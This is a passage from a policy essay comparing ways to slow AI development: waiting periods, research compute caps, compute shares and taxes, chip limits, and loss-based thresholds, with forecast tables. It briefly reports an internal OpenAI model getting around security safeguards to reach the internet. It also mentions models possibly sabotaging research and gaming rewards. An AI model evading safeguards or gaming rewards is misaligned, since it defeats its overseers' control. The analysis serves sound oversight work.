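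This assumes that development stops during the wait. In practice, the developer would continue development using the best model that had completed the waiting period. To see how much this matters, suppose the first model has a level of 1 and each round of development adds 20% of the level of the model used in it.

Without a wait, the newest model always helps, so each round multiplies the level by 1.2. Eighteen 20-day rounds fit into 360 days and raise the level to about 27. With a 90-day wait, only the original model can help with the first six rounds. Each of these adds 0.2, which brings the level to 2.2 after 120 days. Better models then become available, but the one that helps is always five rounds behind the newest. After 360 days the level is about 8.

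| Development time | No wait | 90-day wait, work continues with older models | 90-day wait, all development stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 days (level after 540 days) | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 20 days (level after 360 days) | 27 | 8 | 2 |

The wait makes hardly any difference when cycles are long, provided work continues. When cycles are short, it removes more than two thirds of the growth, though the developer still improves its models eightfold in a year. The gain per round is invented, but the contrast between long and short cycles does not depend on its exact size.

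A wait may also rule out the most extreme outcome, infinite growth in a finite time. Ord proved that this requires generation times to shrink towards zero. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build a later one, a chain in which each model helps to build the next could have only about four generations a year, and generation times could not fall below 90 days. This is an inference from Ord's theorem. Growth could still be very fast, because the wait does not limit how much each generation adds. If every generation made research ten times as fast, four generations would make it 10,000 times as fast.

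The inference also requires a rule without large gaps. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer that compared each model only with the one just before it could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. Wang's version prevents this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger the rule. Neither version would clearly stop an AI system from rewriting the software it works through while its weights stay the same, a shortcut that Ord also raised.

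### What forecasting models predict

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how long Amodei's proposals would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

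| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly the length of the wait, and later ones by about twice that or a little more. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay doesn't grow by a full wait with each generation of models because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. The middle column of the earlier table shows the same effect.

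Even these figures rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed. The 14-day estimate assumes that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their agreement with Lifland does not confirm that the model is right.

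*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of it in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a measured improvement has real value outside the experiment. This judgment improves by 0.5 standard deviations, instead of 3, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. With no waiting period, changing this one assumption delays the second of Lifland's milestones from June 2027 to February 2029.

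How much a delay matters also depends on when AI would otherwise be able to do nearly all white-collar work. If that would happen by the middle of 2027, a rule that starts in January would take effect only about six months beforehand, and an extra five months would nearly double that time. If it is more than two years away, five months matters less.

The delay would probably be shorter if AI progress did not accelerate quickly, since the AI Futures Project expects a lag to have larger effects when it does. The group counts this as an advantage because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to change little, so they have less reason to oppose it.

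#### Delaying a training run

Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

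Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI, by contrast, held back the training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he added that the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect slightly.

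Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may lose customers to its rivals, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so it starts the run with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. The postponement also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model. On these estimates, the 14-day wait would slow progress more than the six-week delay, provided Anthropic kept applying it.

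The security work may matter more than the two or three days. Fixing 18,000 flaws makes theft harder even if it doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a forecast of their arrival date leaves out this benefit.

### Are the waits long enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström meant this as an optimistic estimate, because it assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows research to continue, is less than half as long.

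The legal proposal's 126 days, about a third of a year, also fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for safety research. Lifland welcomed the 60 to 90 days but would make the period longer. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China allows, which would probably take an international agreement. Amodei seems more hopeful that the right domestic choices could make the risks very small.

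Amodei presents Anthropic's wait as a "first small step", and the company may lengthen it. His legislation would also let the agency require waits well over 90 days. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the waits are too short, if someone does extend them. A short wait also gives developers and auditors practice in deciding which models and kinds of work it covers, a benefit that Lifland acknowledges. Those questions would be hard to settle for the first time during a rapid acceleration.

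In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long, and by about 2.1 days when it is 60. If the ratio stayed near two for longer waits, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by a year, and the AI Futures Project's nine months would delay it by about a year and a half. These estimates are rough, and the ratio may keep falling as waits get longer, in which case the delays would be shorter.

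Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic has not adopted one on its own. Häggström objects to this too, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. A longer wait would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals did not have to observe it, and the forecasts above do not account for this.

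## What would limits on computing power do?

Limits on compute reduce the number of chips a developer can use for research. Without them, a developer that has to use older models in its research can still put every chip it owns into that work. A government could limit the size of a single training run, the total compute used for research, or the number of chips a developer can get. It could also require developers to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety, or tax the compute they use for research.

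### A ceiling on training runs

A ceiling would forbid any training run above a set size, say 10^26 FLOP. Existing laws use such numbers only to decide which models need reporting or testing. A developer at the ceiling could not improve its next model by making the run bigger, so each round of the research loop would add less. But it could still make the run more efficient, and it could use most of its research compute to find ways to do so. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about 10% of a developer's research compute, and that the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and similar work. The 10% figure comes mainly from one developer in one year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which spend much more on experiments than on final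 runs.

The ceiling is also easy to set too high. In December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^26 would therefore have allowed these models. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, and since June it has recommended that rules apply from 10^25. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also warned against rules that consider only the size of single training runs and ignore what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

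A ceiling is still useful alongside other limits because a developer can pass off an experiment as customer service more easily than it can disguise an enormous training run. *How should you slow down AI progress* therefore keeps a ceiling as a backstop. The ceiling would also prevent a developer from using a whole year's research allowance on one run.

### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal for a research compute cap is the most detailed. In their example, the developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, while safety research and safeguards against misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

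They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

A cap on computing power weakens the research feedback loop as soon as chips move from research to other uses, because researchers then have less compute for experiments, for training and for the AI agents that help them.

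Much depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a longer definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research, and they don't worry much about activities that need little compute. The simplest robust rule would count everything a developer does. They rejected it because it would stop developers from using the freed compute for safety and would limit public access to models, which spreads knowledge of what AI can do.

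Some evidence suggests that research compute contributed a lot to Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments need compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI sped up its staff. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the growth in research effort. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. But if the argument is right, a cap on compute would take away something the acceleration depended on.

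Cutting research's share of a developer's compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. But if the developer's total compute triples each year, research compute returns to its pre-cap level after about 16 months. That is still 4.3 times less than it would have been without the cap, but the government would have to lower the percentage to reduce the absolute amount again.

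### Why a tenfold cut might slow progress sixfold

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model suggest that cutting a developer's research compute tenfold would make progress about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). At the central estimate, six months of progress would take three years.

The reason it isn't ten times slower is that the developer keeps the model it already has. Let *E* be that model's capability, measured by all the training it has received, with each operation weighted by how efficient the software was at the time. Let *T* be the number of training operations per year and *S* the efficiency of the software. Each year of training adds *T* × *S* to *E*, so

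growth rate of *E* = *T* × *S* / *E*

When *T* falls tenfold, so does the growth rate. But for a while software improves faster than *E* grows, so the growth rate recovers. The recovery ends when capability and software are growing at the same rate, and from then on capability grows only as fast as software improves.

Software also improves more slowly. The developer runs fewer experiments, which lowers research effort by some factor *k*. With less hardware, it also needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has to find harder ideas.

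Let *c* be the factor by which compute falls and *N* the factor by which progress slows. Compare the two cases at the same capability *E*. If growth is *N* times slower, *T* × *S* must be *N* times smaller. Since *T* is *c* times smaller, *S* must be *c*/*N* times larger. Under the growth law for software, in which ideas get harder to find at a rate set by the exponent *b*, this extra software slows research by a further factor of (*c*/*N*)^*b*. So

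*N* = *k* × (*c*/*N*)^*b*

and solving for *N* gives

*N* = (*k* × *c*^*b*)^(1/(1 + *b*))

Suppose compute falls tenfold, research effort varies with the square root of compute, and *b* is 1. Then *k* is 3.16, and *N* is the square root of 31.6, or about 5.6. To reach any given capability, the developer needs software about 1.8 times as efficient as it would have needed without the cut.

These inputs are only illustrative. The table shows how the slowdown from a tenfold cut changes with them.

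| Fall in research effort (*k*) | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 3.16 times | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 times | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The slowdown is only *k* when ideas barely get harder to find (*b* close to 0), and it approaches the full factor of ten when they get harder to find very quickly. A low *b* also makes a runaway research loop possible, so the cut has the smallest effect in the scenarios its supporters are most worried about.

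The most important unknown in the simulations is how fast software is improving now, followed by how much research effort depends on experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. They compared a developer whose compute is cut tenfold and then frozen with one whose compute is frozen at its current level. A real developer would otherwise keep buying chips, so it would lose more from the cut. The model also treats training as one continuous run, although developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes longer with fewer chips. Both simplifications make the estimated slowdown too small. On the other hand, the slowdown is closer to fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding.

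The formula also gives a rough check on Dean and Larsen's estimate. A 15% cap makes *c* about 4.3. With the same square-root rule and *b* equal to 1, progress becomes about three times slower. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken six months would take 18 months, a delay of a year. A slower explosion would mean a longer delay at first, but the developer's total compute would also have more time to grow and loosen the cap.

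### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A government could instead set minimum shares of compute for uses other than capabilities research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. A developer that had been using 64% of its compute for capabilities research would have to cut that share by a factor of nearly 13, and the illustrative formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about seven. A minimum of 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

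Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group proposes that auditors enforce transparency instead. The developer would have to publish all code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. If a company secretly used this share to improve its models, the publication rule would give its rivals access to the improvements.

Extra compute for safety research has to come from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If the extra compute comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, and the research feedback loop is just as strong. If it comes from capabilities research, new models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time before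 each level of capability but also means the world spends longer at each dangerous level.

In Gan's main scenario, taking the compute from customers and spending it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. So in this model a regulator can remove much of the risk without slowing capabilities research. The probabilities come from judgments about risk and are not forecasts.

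The result changes once research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Above that share, customers lose less if the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That fits Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown fairly well and suggests that the extra safety compute should come from capabilities research.

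#### Does serving more customers strengthen the revenue loop?

If a cap moved Anthropic's chips from research to customers, the company could probably sell much of their output, and the extra revenue could pay for more chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' compute rises from 19% to 51% of the total, a factor of 2.7. If revenue and the number of chips the developer buys in the next round rise by the same factor, its total compute will be 2.7 times what it would have been. Research's 19% share will then equal 51% of the compute the developer would otherwise have had, still below the original 64%. But if this happens again in the following round, research will have more compute than it would have had with no cap.

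This is an extreme case. The developer would probably have to lower its prices to sell nearly three times as much. Some chips bought for training may also be poorly suited to serving customers, a risk that Anthropic's filing mentions. New data centres take a year or two to build, and investors may offer a company less money to build them if its models improve slowly. The revenue loop would therefore be unlikely to cancel out the cap's effect within the first year or two, though it could seriously weaken a cap that lasted longer.

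A limit on research compute would solve this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress* recommends an annual limit for each company. A developer could then earn any amount from customers, but it could not use more compute for research. The government could raise the limit gradually. It could also reward safety work by setting a higher limit for companies with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress safely.

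### A tax on research compute

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining the cap with a tax on the compute just below it. Small developers would pay nothing. Above a certain amount, each further unit of research compute would cost more than the last. The tax would weaken the research loop by making the least valuable experiments too expensive. It would also weaken the revenue loop by taking money the developer could have spent on chips.

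Whether a tax or a cap is better depends on how the harm grows. If a catastrophe becomes possible at some threshold, the government needs a limit that nobody can pay to cross. If harm rises gradually, as it might when jobs disappear faster than people can retrain, a tax is better because it lets the most valuable research continue. Companies could also trade permits under a cap, as they do for carbon emissions, but this suits AI less well. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, whereas the same amount of computing power is more dangerous when used for frontier research than in a start-up.

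Setting the rate of a compute tax would be difficult. If it were too low, developers would pay it and carry on, and if it were too high, it would act as a cap on compute at a level nobody had chosen. As AI research becomes more productive, developers will also pay more for each unit of compute, so the tax would discourage them less as the research feedback loop got stronger, unless the government kept raising the rate.

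A tax on customers' use of models would act on the revenue loop instead. Developers would have less money for research, but the tax would also make serving customers less profitable, so they could make up for the loss by moving chips from that work to research.

### A limit on chips

Limiting chip production or data centre construction would weaken the research, revenue and data loops together. It would not affect chips already in use, however, and developers could protect their research for a while by serving fewer customers. It would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has little to do with the research loop. *How should you slow down AI progress* rejects limits on data centres and chip factories for this reason.

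The best evidence on the effect of scarcer chips comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. Compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, a model's performance depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments. In the long run,

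growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute

where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast too, so the length of tasks also grows half as fast. It would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Using OpenAI's own projection of its spending, the paper expects agents to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued.

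In their paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. As the model predicts, task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

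In this model, slowing the growth of research compute delays progress much more in the long run than a one-off cut does. If research compute falls by a factor of 4.3 and then triples each year as before, progress eventually returns to its old rate, about 16 months behind. If compute grows more slowly from then on, the delay keeps increasing.

But the paper assumes that compute, not labour, limits research on algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, and the paper acknowledges that its forecasts would fail if one began. Forethought, a research group, argues instead in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that scarce compute probably wouldn't stop such an explosion until its late stages. If Forethought is right, limiting chip production would delay the most dangerous period much less than the paper implies.

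### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given capability. A limit stated in FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year, even if nobody breaks it. This is probably the most serious technical objection to compute limits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a factor of 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Its estimate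 is based on prices for open models with a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

If efficiency triples each year, developers need ten times less compute to reach the same capability after about two years. If it grows sixfold each year, this takes only 15 months. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would then permit a model that used to require 10^27. The price of hardware also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together with a threefold gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability about fourfold each year. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to be sure of finding a model with that capability.

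The companies agree that algorithms are important. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to accelerate even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

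#### Algorithms that need large training runs

Some algorithmic improvements help only when training runs are large. An earlier study estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for small runs of 10^16 FLOP. At the scale of 2023 training runs, 72% of the progress it found (measured logarithmically) came from switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Past gains may therefore overstate how much developers could achieve if their training runs stopped growing.

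The advantage of some algorithms depends on the scale at which they are used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this makes little difference to the prospect of a software-only explosion. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, at roughly the scale they are using at the time, so their figures would mostly reflect improvements that work at that scale. Those improvements would remain available if compute stopped growing. By the same reasoning, a ceiling at today's scale would leave most of the current rate of improvement in place and mainly prevent discoveries that need much larger runs. A lower ceiling would slow progress more, because some of today's algorithms would lose much of their advantage.

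#### Can a developer make up for ten times less compute?

Developers with little compute already try to make up for it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered whether companies like these two could close the gap by inventing better algorithms, copying the leaders' algorithms or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. They seem unlikely to invent algorithms faster than the leaders, because experiments also need compute. Copying algorithms helps, but the leaders do it too. Training on a stronger model's outputs probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. Epoch AI concluded that these companies probably can't fully close the gap, but called its evidence limited.

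A limit on every leading developer could be even harder to overcome. MiniMax can train on Claude's outputs because Anthropic had the compute to build Claude. If all the leaders had less compute, there would be no stronger model to learn from.

#### Why a ceiling erodes faster than a cap

New algorithms come largely from experiments. A ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict those experiments, so developers can use about 90% of their research compute to find ways around the ceiling. A cap on research compute also limits the experiments, which slows the progress that would undermine the cap.

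Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that research effort varies with the square root of compute. Under a ceiling, efficiency continues to improve at roughly that rate, and the compute needed for a given model falls tenfold in 15 months. If a cap instead cuts research from 64% to 15% of compute, research effort roughly halves. Efficiency then improves about 2.4-fold a year at first, and a tenfold gain takes more than two and a half years. This calculation leaves out growth in the developer's total compute, which would shorten the time, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lengthen it.

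A cap on research compute can have the same weakness as a ceiling if it applies only to large models. California's SB 27 would limit research compute and impose a waiting period from April 2027, but both rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform larger models that have completed a wait of several months. A developer could therefore avoid the wait by doing its research with small models, and might escape the cap too. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

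## Which limit works better, and what should set its level?

SB 27 would combine a waiting period with a research compute cap, but Lifland and colleagues note that the bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. Legislators will have to decide how much to rely on each limit, and whether to write fixed numbers into the law or tie the limits to something officials can measure or judge.

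In November 2026, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project concluded that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They said they might well change their minds, and that people should push for one tool if it is much easier to get adopted. Leaving politics aside, they would use both. In August, by contrast, the AI Futures Project had recommended choosing either minimum compute shares or a limit on the models used in research.

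Lifland and Dean were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who would rather slow AI by blocking internal deployment than by moving compute. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which a company's staff may use a model only if it passes a risk assessment. A cap can't replace that assessment, because it lets a company use a new model to develop its successor the day training ends, before anyone has tested whether the model would sabotage the work. A cap also slows research in which AI plays little part, which is wasteful if the research loop is the main danger.

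### Today's cycles and much shorter ones

Lifland and Dean would combine a cap with a waiting period because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits. Lifland and colleagues give the same reason for liking SB 27 and expect the wait to help most after AI has taken over the research.

The earlier example shows why. In it, each round of development adds 20% of the level of the model used in that round. Suppose a cap cuts the gain from each round to a third of its size, roughly the slowdown the illustrative formula gave for a 15% cap.

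| Development time | No rule | 90-day wait | Cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 days (level after 540 days) | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 20 days (level after 360 days) | 27 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 days (level after 360 days) | 500,000 | 135 | 104 | 14 |

With long rounds, the cap removes about two thirds of the growth, while the wait removes less than a tenth. Adding the wait to the cap makes almost no difference. With five-day rounds, the two rules are about equally strong, and adding the wait to the cap lowers the final level from 104 to 14.

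Five-day rounds would be extraordinarily fast. Without any rule, the level would double every 19 days, whereas software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months even if it grows sixfold a year. A longer wait catches up with the cap sooner. If progress would grow at a rate *R* without any rule, a wait of *D* days reduces the rate to some *r* that satisfies *r* = *R* × e^(−*rD*), because research depends on the model of *D* days ago. A cap that slows progress *N* times reduces the rate to *R*/*N*. The two are equal when

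*R* = *N* × ln *N* / *D*

With a threefold slowdown and a nine-month wait, this happens when unrestricted progress doubles about every 57 days. So a 90-day wait adds little to a strict cap until AI research is several times faster than it is today, but a nine-month wait starts to matter much earlier.

The calculation assumes that the cap's effect stays the same. The effect might grow once AI agents do the research, because the agents also run on chips, so a cap would reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments.

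### Customers, cheating and adjustment

Neither limit has to hurt customers much at first. A wait on internal use still lets them use the newest model, and a compute cap frees chips to serve them. Both limits hurt customers later by delaying better models. Only a uniform wait also delays their access to finished models.

Cheating is a problem for both limits. Lifland argued that a company could evade almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Small breaches probably matter more under a waiting period than under a compute cap. A company that hides 1% of its compute from a cap gains little extra research, but during a waiting period the same chips could run its newest model for a small group of researchers, who might get many of the model's best ideas.

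A wait also requires a line between permitted and forbidden uses. Under SB 27, a company could test a new model during the wait, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use its output to materially improve frontier training. These uses can overlap, since a model that rewrites the company's training software to fix a security flaw may also make the software faster. Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition but worry that it is too vague to enforce.

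The problem with a cap is the accounting. The bill counts operations but lets each company choose how to measure them, so a company with many kinds of chips could choose the method, and assign the chips, to make its research share look small. Both tools also have a loophole. Start-ups could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without having to wait, and their compute would not count towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer.

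A cap is easier to adjust than a wait. Dean and Larsen present their cap as a slider running from faster to slower, and a regulator could change the percentage by a few points and see results once the company had moved its chips. Shortening a wait has a more abrupt effect. If a government abolished a nine-month wait, researchers would get nine months' worth of better models at once.

### Fixed numbers or measured capability?

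Most current proposals use fixed numbers, such as a 15% cap or a 60-day wait. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), would accept as a stopgap a six-month wait, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on research compute of either zero or 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

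Under a six-month wait, researchers would still get better models every month, but six months late, whereas under the ban they would keep using models from January 2026 until someone changed the law. The 10% limit would also tighten automatically because it is based on spending at a fixed date. If a company's total compute tripled in the following year, the limit would be only about 3% of the new total.

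Fixed numbers are easy to understand and don't require agreement about how dangerous a model is. But someone has to choose them in advance, and a number that is sensible in 2027 may be far too loose or too strict in 2028. This may matter less for compute shares than expected. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable.

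Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, a government would track a combined capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and change the minimum compute shares if models improved too quickly. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models, and some benchmarks would be private to make them harder to game.

Tying a limit to test scores corrects for better algorithms, which a limit on compute alone does not. But the scores are too imprecise to settle close cases. Some of METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration were above a doubling and others were below, so whether a rule set at that point applied would have depended on the method. A limit would also give companies a reason to seek low scores, whereas they now gain from high ones, and they could get low scores by testing a model with poor tools or too little time.

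### Predicting text

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure from an earlier stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that actually follows, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

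Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, perplexity tracks the main source of progress. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that OpenAI had privately tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019, and that from GPT-3.5 onwards it tested them on internal code kept out of training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76.

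That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. Such small changes accompany large differences in ability, so a limit would have to be very precise.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Perplexity would therefore determine when a developer must stop, but someone would still have to judge when it may continue.

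A perplexity limit has an advantage over a ceiling in FLOP. Better pretraining algorithms lower perplexity, as more chips do, so they would not erode the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but, for this reason, thought it much better than compute alone.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

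Kaplan's figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference arose after pretraining and is about three times the average gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models in 2026. A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equally capable.

Companies could easily game a loss-based limit because each measures loss on its own private code. Some code is harder to predict, so a company could make its model look weaker by choosing a harder test. For the same reason, nobody can compare OpenAI's figures directly with Anthropic's. An outside body with its own secret test could fix both problems, though a company might still keep certain material out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

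Kaplan warned that relying on reinforcement learning could be "a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to score highly in ways its developers did not intend, so a limit that pushes research toward it could make models less safe without slowing their development.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because the companies would put more effort into later training. A research compute cap would avoid this gap because it also counts reinforcement learning.

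### Who decides what is too dangerous?

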